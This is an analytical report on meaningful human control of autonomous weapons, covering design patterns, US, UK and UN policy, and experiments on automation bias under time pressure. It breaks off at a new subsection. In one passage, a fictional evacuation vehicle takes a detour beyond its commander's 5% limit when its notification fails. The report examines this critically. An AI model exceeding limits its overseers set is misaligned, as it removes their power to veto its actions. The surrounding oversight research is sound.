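The Dutch research organisation TNO has tried to turn such principles into working methods. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) starts from the rule that people make all moral decisions, and machines may carry out a moral decision only after a person has made it. A moral decision is any decision that affects human values, which includes far more than the decision to fire. Sorting contacts into friendly and hostile counts, even when software does it, because someone may later use force based on that label.

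The boundary between carrying out an order and interpreting it is hard to draw. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that the crew made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship has a little more latitude, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has a great deal. Van Diggelen and colleagues leave the boundary to expert judgement.

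Their method repeats a cycle of analysis, design and evaluation. In the analysis, the team works out what the software senses and how predictable it is, who makes which decisions, what these people know, and how much time they have. Soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians then go through scenarios, including ones where things go wrong, and look for moments when values conflict. When a robot searches a house for terrorists, for example, the residents' privacy conflicts with the safety of the neighbourhood.

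In the design phase, the team can restrict the machine to suitable conditions, divide the work better between people and machines, or give the machine a model of morality, an approach that van Diggelen and colleagues call controversial and immature. They illustrate the first option with Goalkeeper, a naval system that shoots down missiles. Crews use its autonomous mode only in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. For the evaluation, the team asks whether people felt in control, had the expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well, and later found the team's decisions morally acceptable.

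Van Diggelen and colleagues ran the first round of this cycle with eight soldiers. Each walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where an explosion had hit a block of flats, working with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Several said that control was important but should not mean approving many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The researchers then added requirements to limit the communication load and to show each robot's location and activity. At a workshop a week later, one soldier wanted care to always come before speed.

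Eight people's impressions are a good way to discover what an interface lacks, but they can't show that fewer approvals lead to better decisions. Mistakenly approving a robot's search also does much less harm than mistakenly approving a strike.

The complaint about approvals points to a choice between controlling a machine as events unfold and instructing it beforehand, which Van Diggelen and colleagues call real-time control and prior control. People exercising real-time control can know the situation but may have no time to think about it, while those exercising prior control have time to think but must imagine the situation. Their chapter recommends making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

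Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, develop this into five patterns:

| Pattern | Who decides what, and when | What people need to understand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | One person directs or supervises the machine's actions as they happen | The present situation | A small reconnaissance drone |
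| Distributed real-time control | Several people share those decisions as events unfold | The present situation, pieced together among them | A Reaper drone with a pilot, sensor operator, mission coordinator and analyst |
| Prior control | A person lays down the machine's actions, and it carries them out later | What the machine is likely to meet | Harpy, a munition that searches for a specified type of radar for up to two hours |
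| Goal-based control | A person sets a goal beforehand, and the machine chooses the actions | What the machine is likely to meet, and how it turns goals into actions | The fictional microdrones in the film *Slaughterbots*, each with a face to find |
| Human–machine teaming | People and machines coordinate during the task, and the person stays ready to step in | When trust in the machine is justified | Two soldiers and two robots searching a building |

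When several people share control, none of them needs all the information as long as the group has it, so communication between them is part of the interface. If the analyst has seen the bus but the approving officer has not, the strike may go ahead even though the group knows about the children. The real-time pattern includes both operators who direct every action and supervisors who only step in, so anyone comparing interfaces cannot use it to distinguish management by consent from management by exception.

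Armed forces turn to prior control when the radio link is unreliable, when a transmission would reveal the drone, when events move too fast, or when there are too many machines to supervise. The person giving the instructions then has to foresee every moral risk the machine may meet. The paper describes a hypothetical drone that photographs a village along a route chosen to avoid sacred buildings. If a funeral procession appears on the route and nobody has given instructions about funerals, the operator may have lost control. Harpy's two-hour limit shortens the period the operator has to foresee, and its makers did not design it for unpredictable places such as cities.

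Setting a goal demands more. A driver who enters a destination into a navigation system understands the system well enough, because the roads exist and the system follows basic traffic rules. Someone who sends a microdrone after a face would have to know what it does when the face is half hidden, when someone else looks similar, or when bystanders surround the target. Van Diggelen and colleagues think an operator is unlikely to know all this, so they conclude that the weapon in the film is not under meaningful control. They judged teaming not yet feasible because AI showed only elementary teamwork. Better software could change that judgement, but soldiers would still need time with a particular machine to learn when to trust it.

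The paper advises designers to have a compelling reason for choosing a pattern further down the table, since each step down makes testing harder and responsibility less clear. It concedes that the selection of five patterns is somewhat arbitrary, as its scheme allows 27 combinations. Because it works from theory and examples, the paper helps a design team ask what an operator must know, but it does not measure which pattern leads to fewer mistakes.

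### Reviewing each attack

Article 36 locates human control in a person's decision about each attack. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Peter Asaro does too, and he insists that the decision be made close in time to the attack. The law of war forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for deciding when harm is excessive, so a person has to judge it for the particular target and the civilians nearby. Article 36 adds that the law draws its authority from people who could break it but choose to comply, and that a machine cannot make that choice. A decision made shortly before an attack can also take account of recent changes, such as a bus stopping beside the targeted truck.

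Review easily becomes a formality. A person who has 20 seconds and a label adds little beyond formal approval. Van Diggelen and colleagues, in their 2023 chapter, borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, because the operator absorbs the blame for a badly designed system much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. An empty review may even do harm if engineers and commanders take less care because they expect someone to check.

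Supporters can answer that an empty review never met their definition of meaningful human control, since Article 36 asked for information as well as action. This is a good answer when commanders can slow the pace, but it does not help the ship's officer who has 16 seconds.

### Deciding earlier

For the ship, it makes more sense to exercise control before the missile appears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the scholar Roorda's argument that people can keep sufficient control without approving each attack, provided that commanders follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, when they decide to deploy the weapon. A captain could decide in harbour, with a lawyer and an engineer present, that the ship's defences may fire without further approval at anything approaching at 900 metres per second just above the water, in one sector and between certain hours. With a week to think,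 the three of them may well judge this better than a single officer who has 16 seconds to decide.

Design choices have an even wider effect, because an officer cannot correct what the software never displays. Roff and Moyes therefore want the requirement for human control built into design and development. They doubt that engineers will do this unless governments and others demand it.

But people who decide early cannot foresee the particular case. A commander who permits attacks on launchers along a certain road does not know about the bus. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also question whether commanders will understand what they are permitting. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in the particular place it would be used, the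 chance that the enemy will tamper with it, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. A general can follow the procedure without being able to assess these things.

Whoever authorizes a weapon's use can forecast its effects more realistically by limiting it to a smaller area, a shorter time and a more distinctive target. This can work at sea, but in a village, limits tight enough to exclude every bus would leave almost nothing the weapon could attack, so someone still has to look before the strike.

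Early decisions can still make that last look more useful. Suppose the commander rules in the morning that nobody may strike while a bus is within 100 metres. Software can then hold the strike as soon as it detects a bus there, and the officer can use the forty seconds to consider whatever the rule did not cover. The 2023 TNO chapter includes a pattern like this, in which people decide in advance and again at the last moment. The pattern saves time without taking judgement away from the officer, provided the software reliably detects buses and the officer knows how often it misses them.

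### Command in place of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to drop the word "control". They build on mission command, an approach of Prussian origin that many Western armies say they follow. The commander states a mission's purpose, desired result and limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Kate Devitt had used the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for instructions that people give a weapon in advance, modelled on the directives patients write about future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues apply the phrase to machines that act on a commander's intent.

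Their case is partly practical. Constant supervision requires a constant radio link, which the enemy can jam. It also sacrifices the speed that armed forces want from autonomous systems. And armies have long held commanders responsible for subordinates they cannot watch, such as a patrol sent over a hill.

They illustrate this with a fictional evacuation of a wounded soldier. An unmanned vehicle offers the commander three routes, with estimates of travel time and the risk of detection. The commander chooses a partly covered track, prioritizes concealment over speed, and tells the vehicle to send a notification and a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, but the vehicle's message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through.

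One objection is that command presumes a subordinate who can answer for what they do. A lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order, notice a danger the order did not mention, and face a court martial. When a captain commands a lieutenant, both are responsible for the result, but if a machine replaces the lieutenant, only the captain is responsible, even though the captain has delegated just as much. Hepworth and colleagues themselves accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not extend to machines.

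They reply that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a machine. The commander keeps authority and accountability, and the armed forces add certification, training and records of what the machine did. This makes clear who must answer for an attack, but it doesn't establish that anyone understood the machine well enough to satisfy the tracing condition, or considered the civilians who were actually there.

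The dispute is also narrower than the change of name suggests. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, whereas Roff and Moyes and the TNO researchers include decisions that people make beforehand. Giving a machine an intent and some limits looks much like goal-based control, with elements of teaming. Hussein Abbass co-wrote both *Meaningful Human Command* and the 2025 paper on patterns, but the patterns paper requires the person who sets a goal to predict what the machine will do with it. Under *Meaningful Human Command*, commanders would not always have to predict this, and designers would instead try to shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences.

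In the detour example, the commander had set a limit of 5% and asked for a message, but the vehicle exceeded the limit when the message failed. In effect, the system switched from management by consent to management by exception just when the commander could no longer veto anything. That may be right when a soldier is bleeding and exceeding the limit means a longer drive. If the limit were on how many civilians a strike might kill, the designers would have to make the weapon hold its fire by default until someone answered.

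## What laws and military policies require of the interface

Governments can also set rules for what a weapon does when no operator responds. The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. A later version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

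The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the phrase as calling for broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not for manual control. On this reading, a commander can assess an area, decide to send a weapon there, and leave it to operate alone. The flexible wording helps because no single level of judgement would suit both a ship's officer with 16 seconds to decide and a headquarters with all day. But an engineer can't test a screen against the word "appropriate", so the more specific clauses matter more to a designer.

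### What a designer would have to build

The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for instance because it clearly separates the actions they must perform from those the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology and its data sources must be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must be able to audit and explain them. Designers must do more to meet these requirements when a mistaken attack could do more harm.

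For the truck in the village, the screen would have to show whether the officer or the software chooses the moment of launch, whether the tracker is still following the truck, and how to turn automatic tracking off. This information would help the officer, but a screen could show the system's status correctly and still leave out the school bus. The Department of Defense says the purpose of these rules is "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets. Whether a screen without the bus meets that purpose could depend on how strict the reviewer is.

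The glossary gives the strict reviewer some support by listing "faulty human-machine interaction" as a possible cause of failure, alongside jamming and coding errors. Designers therefore have to treat a misleading display as they would any other defect. They must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level, though not to zero, while the weapon still does its job. The armed services must also certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement, so an interface can still comply even if it confuses newcomers.

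### Time limits for the weapon

The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a timeframe and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. An engineer could meet this requirement with a timer and a boundary on a map. The clause limits how long a machine may keep acting on an earlier decision, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum amount of time to make another.

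It also covers radio failure. Unlike the vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' evacuation story, an armed system would have to stop its attack if it could neither keep to its commander's intentions nor reach an operator.

The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon comes closer to specifying how much time the operator must have. Operators must be able to step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Engineers could turn this requirement into a time limit in seconds. Suppose an operator needs eight seconds to notice and understand a mistake, and the stop command takes two more to reach the weapon. If the weapon hits a target six seconds after selecting it, the operator can't prevent the first mistaken hit, only later ones. Whether the weapon complies then depends on how much damage one mistake would do. It may comply if the mistake would only waste an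 interceptor on a flock of birds, but not if it would hit a bus.

### Approval of each attack

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz, who formerly directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that doesn't exist. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made the same point before the 2023 update in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, writing that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the department's policy. The 2023 text doesn't use the phrase either.

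The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who selects a particular truck on a screen for a weapon to attack is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. An officer who sends a munition to attack any rocket launcher it finds along a road is using an autonomous weapon, which the directive permits but normally subjects to extra review.

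The Department of Defense allows the software in a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank them, and choose when to fire, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. In the village, the officer could select the truck and the software could launch while the bus was still beside it. The weapon would remain semi-autonomous even though no person chose the moment to fire. The law of war would still apply to the strike, and the officer would still have a duty of care.

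In the extra review for autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces put it into use. For the second approval, they check that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement. A trial with mislabelled drilling rigs could supply the required evidence, but the directive sets no pass mark.

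The weapons exempt from senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if those systems fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. The ship's defences would qualify. The exemption for these defensive systems is easy to justify because time is inherently scarce and the targets are machines. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on the assumption that a person who selects a target has judged it, but a 20-second review gives little reason to believe that. Both kinds of weapon must still meet the general interface and testing rules.

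The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver, giving its reasons, the system concerned and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues want further notice when a waiver runs longer than expected. The interface rules still apply under a waiver, but senior officials no longer check whether they have been followed.

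The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it arguably does not cover software that only recommends targets and is not part of any weapon, even if it sends a headquarters 1,000 proposals a day. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would extend the interface rules to the stage at which software filters which vehicles people look at.

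### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then to review it every year to keep up with AI. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published a call for tighter definitions. Designers therefore need to check the 2023 requirements against whatever replaces them.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order, worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also fears an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting allied troops or local people, to make the host country close its bases or airspace to American forces. He also asked how the new policy would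 guard against the risks of targeting recommendations from decision-support systems.

His letter doesn't show that the rewrite would weaken anything, but there were reasons to expect pressure in that direction. A January 2026 strategy memo from the defence secretary, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, included the line "speed wins". A yearly review could equally help interface designers if the Pentagon used it to add lessons from accidents and trials.

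### The Senate's draft law

Congress could put stricter requirements into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The vote was 18 to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports, essentially bans lethal force by AI or autonomous technology without that judgment.

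The draft then partly explains what the phrase means. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists its main requirements. Systems must let human operators supervise them, intervene or terminate, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. They must also give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Liang's list does not include the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants.

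A manual fallback can be hard to provide. At a headquarters, staff could go back to assembling target files themselves. On the ship, manual controls help only if the crew can use them within 16 seconds, and a munition that has lost its radio link can't receive commands. The directive's rule that the weapon must end the attack is more practical for the munition. A fallback also depends on people who remember how to do the work. Another section of the draft would have the Pentagon assess how the use of AI affects essential warfighting skills, and the results would show how much to rely on manual control.

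Records of target selection would help investigators find out why the software put the truck on the list. They would be more useful if designers also stored what the officer saw, which evidence the officer opened, and when the officer gave approval. Investigators could then measure actual review times instead of relying on anonymous accounts like those from Gaza. If an officer stops a strike on a drilling rig and the staff report it to the repository as a near miss, the armed forces could begin to learn how many errors their reviewers catch, although the count would still leave out mistakes that nobody notices.

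Liang notes that the draft gives the Pentagon's office for operational testing an important role in enforcing these requirements. The office would have to ensure that the systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It calls for an updated policy within a year of the bill becoming law, with procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating the use of force. An interface could meet that requirement with named accounts and a log, but these alone would not satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

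In July 2026, neither version was law, and Liang said the Senate provisions faced an uncertain path through Congress. The two chambers must agree on a single text, which Basumallik and colleagues warn may differ substantially from both drafts. They also note that the Senate draft doesn't mention the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could keep granting them.

### The UN talks

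International negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. A group of government experts has met there for years. In 2023, the group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and give operators suitable training and instructions. By 2025, its working draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American term, judgement, with the campaigners' term, control, and makes the amount of each depend on the context.

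The convention's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Delegates instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is complete.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, arguing that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigning groups, counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, which was not enough under the consensus rule. The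 Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wanted a treaty. Three days before the conference ended, its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The ICRC later regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate. Its proposals, which date from 2021, would ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and weapons designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit targets, duration and area, and require effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation, though they give no figure for "timely".

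Russia is right that existing law applies to an attack with an autonomous weapon. But the seven states have a point, because that law doesn't specify what an engineer should put on the screen. A treaty might not be much more specific, since a text that 128 states can all accept is likely to be at least as flexible as the American directive. Its main advantage would be durability, because a president can order a new directive in 90 days but cannot rewrite a treaty alone.

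### British policy and a comparison

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy uses similarly flexible language, requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so the policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack either. It is stricter about understanding, requiring that the relevant people appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and that designers explicitly build in ways to make this possible. The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI sets out how staff should put these principles into practice.

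| Text | Time | Understanding | Power to stop | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapon keeps to the intended timeframe; no minimum for review | Interface that trained operators readily understand; feedback on system status | Clear ways to deactivate functions; supervised weapons stoppable before unacceptable damage | Auditable technology and data sources |
| Senate committee draft (June 2026), as Liang describes it | No minimum listed | Adequate monitoring data | Means to intervene or terminate; manual fallback | Target-selection data and logic; incident repository |
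| UN experts' agreed measures (2023) | Limits on how long a weapon operates | Training and instructions for operators | Not listed | Not listed |
| UK policy principles (2022) | No figure | Ways to understand the system and its outputs, as part of the design | Clearly defined means of human control | Clear human responsibility for outcomes; no specific log |

The screen in the village example, with its symbol marked 94%, would need some changes to comply with these texts. The American directive would require the screen to show what the system was doing and how to switch its functions off. The Senate draft would add a record of why the software chose the truck, and the British principles would call for some way to understand the 94% figure. A designer could do all of this and still give the officer only forty seconds, with no live video and no button for postponing the strike, unless a reviewer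 decided that "appropriate" judgement required more time or either of those features.

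## Experiments on following machine advice under time pressure

Experiments can partly answer whether forty seconds and a symbol marked 94% allow "appropriate" judgement. After a real strike, people may never find out that the recommendation was wrong. Experimenters know the right answers in advance, so they can count how many people catch the software's mistakes and test whether people with less time catch fewer.

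The more useful experiments report separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. An overall rate of agreement isn't enough, because automation bias can show up only when the software is wrong, and greater reliance isn't a fault in itself. If an officer working alone identifies 65% of vehicles correctly and the software identifies 92%, the officer will usually do better by agreeing with it more often.

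### A missile the computer should not have chosen

In the early 2000s, the US Navy was designing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, the operator would have to choose which missile already in the air to send. In an early military experiment, described in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend a missile to the operator.

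The 64 participants were students at the University of Virginia, who trained for about an hour and a half and had to pass a quiz on the symbols. They worked from a printed table showing which missiles could reach the new target and how long remained to redirect each one. Every student made one decision with the plain table and one with a table that also ranked three candidates. The researchers gave half of the students intelligence that the ranking algorithm could not take into account and that made its top-ranked candidate the wrong choice.

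The ranking made students decide significantly faster, with a partial eta squared of 0.37 (anything above 0.14 usually counts as a large effect). The ranking made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but students with a wrong ranking chose the wrong missile significantly more often than students with a correct one (p = 0.024). They also took no longer to decide when the ranking was wrong, which suggests that many did not notice that it conflicted with the intelligence they had.

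Cummings and Guerlain caution that their test doesn't prove the ranking caused the mistakes. The extra intelligence may simply have been harder to use, and each student made only one decision with the ranking. The researchers timed the students but set no deadline, so the experiment shows how a recommendation affects speed but doesn't test how haste affects judgement. It is still a good model of the truck and the school bus, because the person had important information that the software lacked. In the next prototype, the software found the missiles that could reach the target but didn't rank them, and the operator chose among them.

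### Automating the information or the decision

In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published a more direct comparison of automated information and automated decisions. Eighteen people played a targeting simulation, choosing which enemy units to attack and which friendly units to use. They worked either alone, with software that arranged information about the units, or with one of three versions that recommended what to do. The software was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

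People decided faster with reliable automation than on their own. When the 80% reliable software made a mistake, their accuracy fell further if it had recommended a decision than if it had only arranged information. With the 60% reliable software, both kinds of mistake reduced accuracy. A plausible explanation is that people stop checking recommendations that are usually good, but when they get well-arranged information they still have to work out an answer and may notice that something doesn't fit.

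Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Compared with pilots who had no computer advice, those given accurate advice did better and those given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the aircraft rather than tell the pilot what to do.

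In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and people's workload fell. But the more work the automation had been doing, the worse performance was when it failed, and situation awareness suffered too. The harm was most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information, for example by recommending a strike instead of only mapping a truck, a bus and a school. The experiments covered varied tasks, so the meta-analysis is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a targeting headquarters.

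As software becomes more reliable, its remaining errors can become harder to catch. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports an air traffic control task in which people had to spot aircraft on conflicting courses. An aid made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An aid that was right 95% of the time influenced people more than one that was right 75% of the time. A statistical model of their choices suggested that they treated the less reliable aid as an adviser, but let the more reliable one drive their responses more directly. When people overruled wrong advice, they took longer than people making the same judgement without an aid. A schedule based on how long officers take to agree with an aid will therefore leave too little time for them to overrule it when it is wrong.

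### Giving up a correct answer

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, tested how readily people abandon a judgement they have already made when a machine disagrees. The two experiments had 135 and 423 participants, who played the operator of an armed drone. They briefly saw eight photographs, each marked as friend or foe, then had to identify a given target from memory and decide whether to kill it. A robot then gave its advice, and they could change their answer. The advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong.

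*Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (UC Merced, 2024) reports that about two thirds of participants changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. A physical robot had no more influence than one on a screen, and the most humanlike virtual robot earned only modestly more trust than the least humanlike one.

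The photographs had disappeared before the robot gave its opinion, so participants could compare that opinion only with a fading memory. Someone who is unsure and can't look again has some reason to listen to a second opinion, even from a source that may be wrong. The experiments compared different robots, so they don't show whether a human adviser would have been just as persuasive. They give good reason not to ask an officer to confirm a target after the video has disappeared, but they are weaker evidence about an officer who can replay it.

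How readily people follow such advice also varies with their experience of AI. In 2024, Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn published an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could revise their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' self-confidence, and how much testing the adviser was said to have had.

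If the pattern holds among soldiers, a one-day introduction to a targeting system could leave officers more inclined to accept its mistakes than if they had received no introduction. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI and did not train anyone. People with different levels of knowledge also differ in other ways, such as education and occupation, and these differences may explain part of the result.

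### What less time changes

Unlike the experiments above, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) compared a short deadline with a longer one, using a luggage-screening task. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. Some worked alone, while others used an aid of high or low reliability. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image, and the shorter deadline reduced performance with or without the aid. In the second, the aid gave its advice after they inspected the image, and the shorter deadline reduced performance only among those working alone.

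Less time never improved overall performance in either experiment, and people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Later researchers have cited this study both as a sign that time pressure may increase overreliance and as a case in which it reduced reliance. The disagreement is understandable because overall performance can fall either when people accept more wrong advice or when they reject more correct advice.

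Some experiments recorded how much of an image people searched. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey hid each X-ray image and had participants uncover it with the mouse within 5 or 10 seconds. An automated aid was right 85% of the time. With less time, people detected fewer threats and uncovered less of the bags that contained no threat. The aid made them slightly less accurate overall. In a simulated medical search by Rieger and Manzey, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, a highly reliable aid offset the harm from time pressure, although people searched less of the image when they had both the aid and a short deadline. An officer with a reliable aid and little time may likewise approve the right target but look at less of the scene around it, and so miss a bus nearby.

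*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, by Tatasciore and Loft, uses the task closest to supervising drones. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject software's advice on assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions. They caught fewer of the software's errors when they had 12 seconds, which is the clearest evidence in this section that halving review time can weaken review.

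#### Cases in which pressure did less harm

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that time pressure made an automated aid more useful. Their 129 online participants saw 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and said whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw a simulated recognition system's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers told participants the system's accuracy, which was 92.3%.

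The aid raised accuracy from about 63% to 78% when faces were shown for 2 seconds, and from about 68% to 80% when they were shown for 10. The gain was significantly larger with 2 seconds, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.24). People also changed their answers more often with 2 seconds, on 17.7% of trials compared with 14.8%. Hua and colleagues point out that part of this increase can occur without a change in attitude, because people made more mistakes in their first answers and so disagreed more often with a system that was usually right.

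When the system was wrong, its advice reduced accuracy, in relative terms, by 44% with 2 seconds, 45% with 5, and 31% with 10. These differences were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. People who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with less than 7% for people who had been definite.

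Even with help, participants never came close to the system's own accuracy of 92.3%. If only accuracy mattered on such a task, it would be better to remove the person. That argument is less convincing for a strike, because an accuracy score treats missing a launcher and killing a family as equal errors. The person and the system in this experiment also saw only the same two photographs, whereas an officer who knows about the school bus can contribute something the classifier can't, if the interface and the schedule allow it.

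In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. They worked under a time limit for half of the images. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The specialists did better overall with the AI, which also reduced the effect of time pressure. In 7% of the aided assessments, however, a specialist who had been right alone became wrong by following an incorrect AI estimate. The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. It also strengthened anchoring, the influence of a suggested number on a person's own estimate. With or without the time limit, the specialists still gave their first estimate slightly more weight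 than the AI's.

The AI may not have caused all of the 7%. Estimates of tumour cells are known to vary, and a specialist who assessed the same image twice without help might sometimes be right once and wrong once. A control group that repeated the task unaided would have shown how often this happens. The finding about severity is still relevant to targeting, because a count of wrong approvals does not distinguish a slightly low estimate of civilian deaths from one that misses an entire school.

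#### A clock on the screen

A deadline can also make people hurry more than they need to. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online participants to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. People get this right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews. In one condition, participants earned a 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds, with a timer counting down on the screen.

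People took about 30 seconds per review without the time limit and about 20 seconds with it, even though the limit should have made little difference at their untimed pace. Under the limit, they also became worse at accepting correct advice and at rejecting wrong advice, most clearly when the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, which could have written an equally fluent explanation for the opposite answer. Because a countdown can make people decide faster than they need to, designers should measure how officers respond to one before assuming that they use all the time available.

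Spending more time on a decision doesn't guarantee more scrutiny. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who faced higher stakes deliberated for longer yet tended to reject wrong AI advice less often, though this difference was not statistically significant. Across the experiment, longer decisions were associated with more correct resistance to the AI, but the association was weaker when the stakes were high. People were not assigned to think for longer or shorter times, so the slow decisions may simply have been the difficult ones.

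#### Soldiers with four seconds

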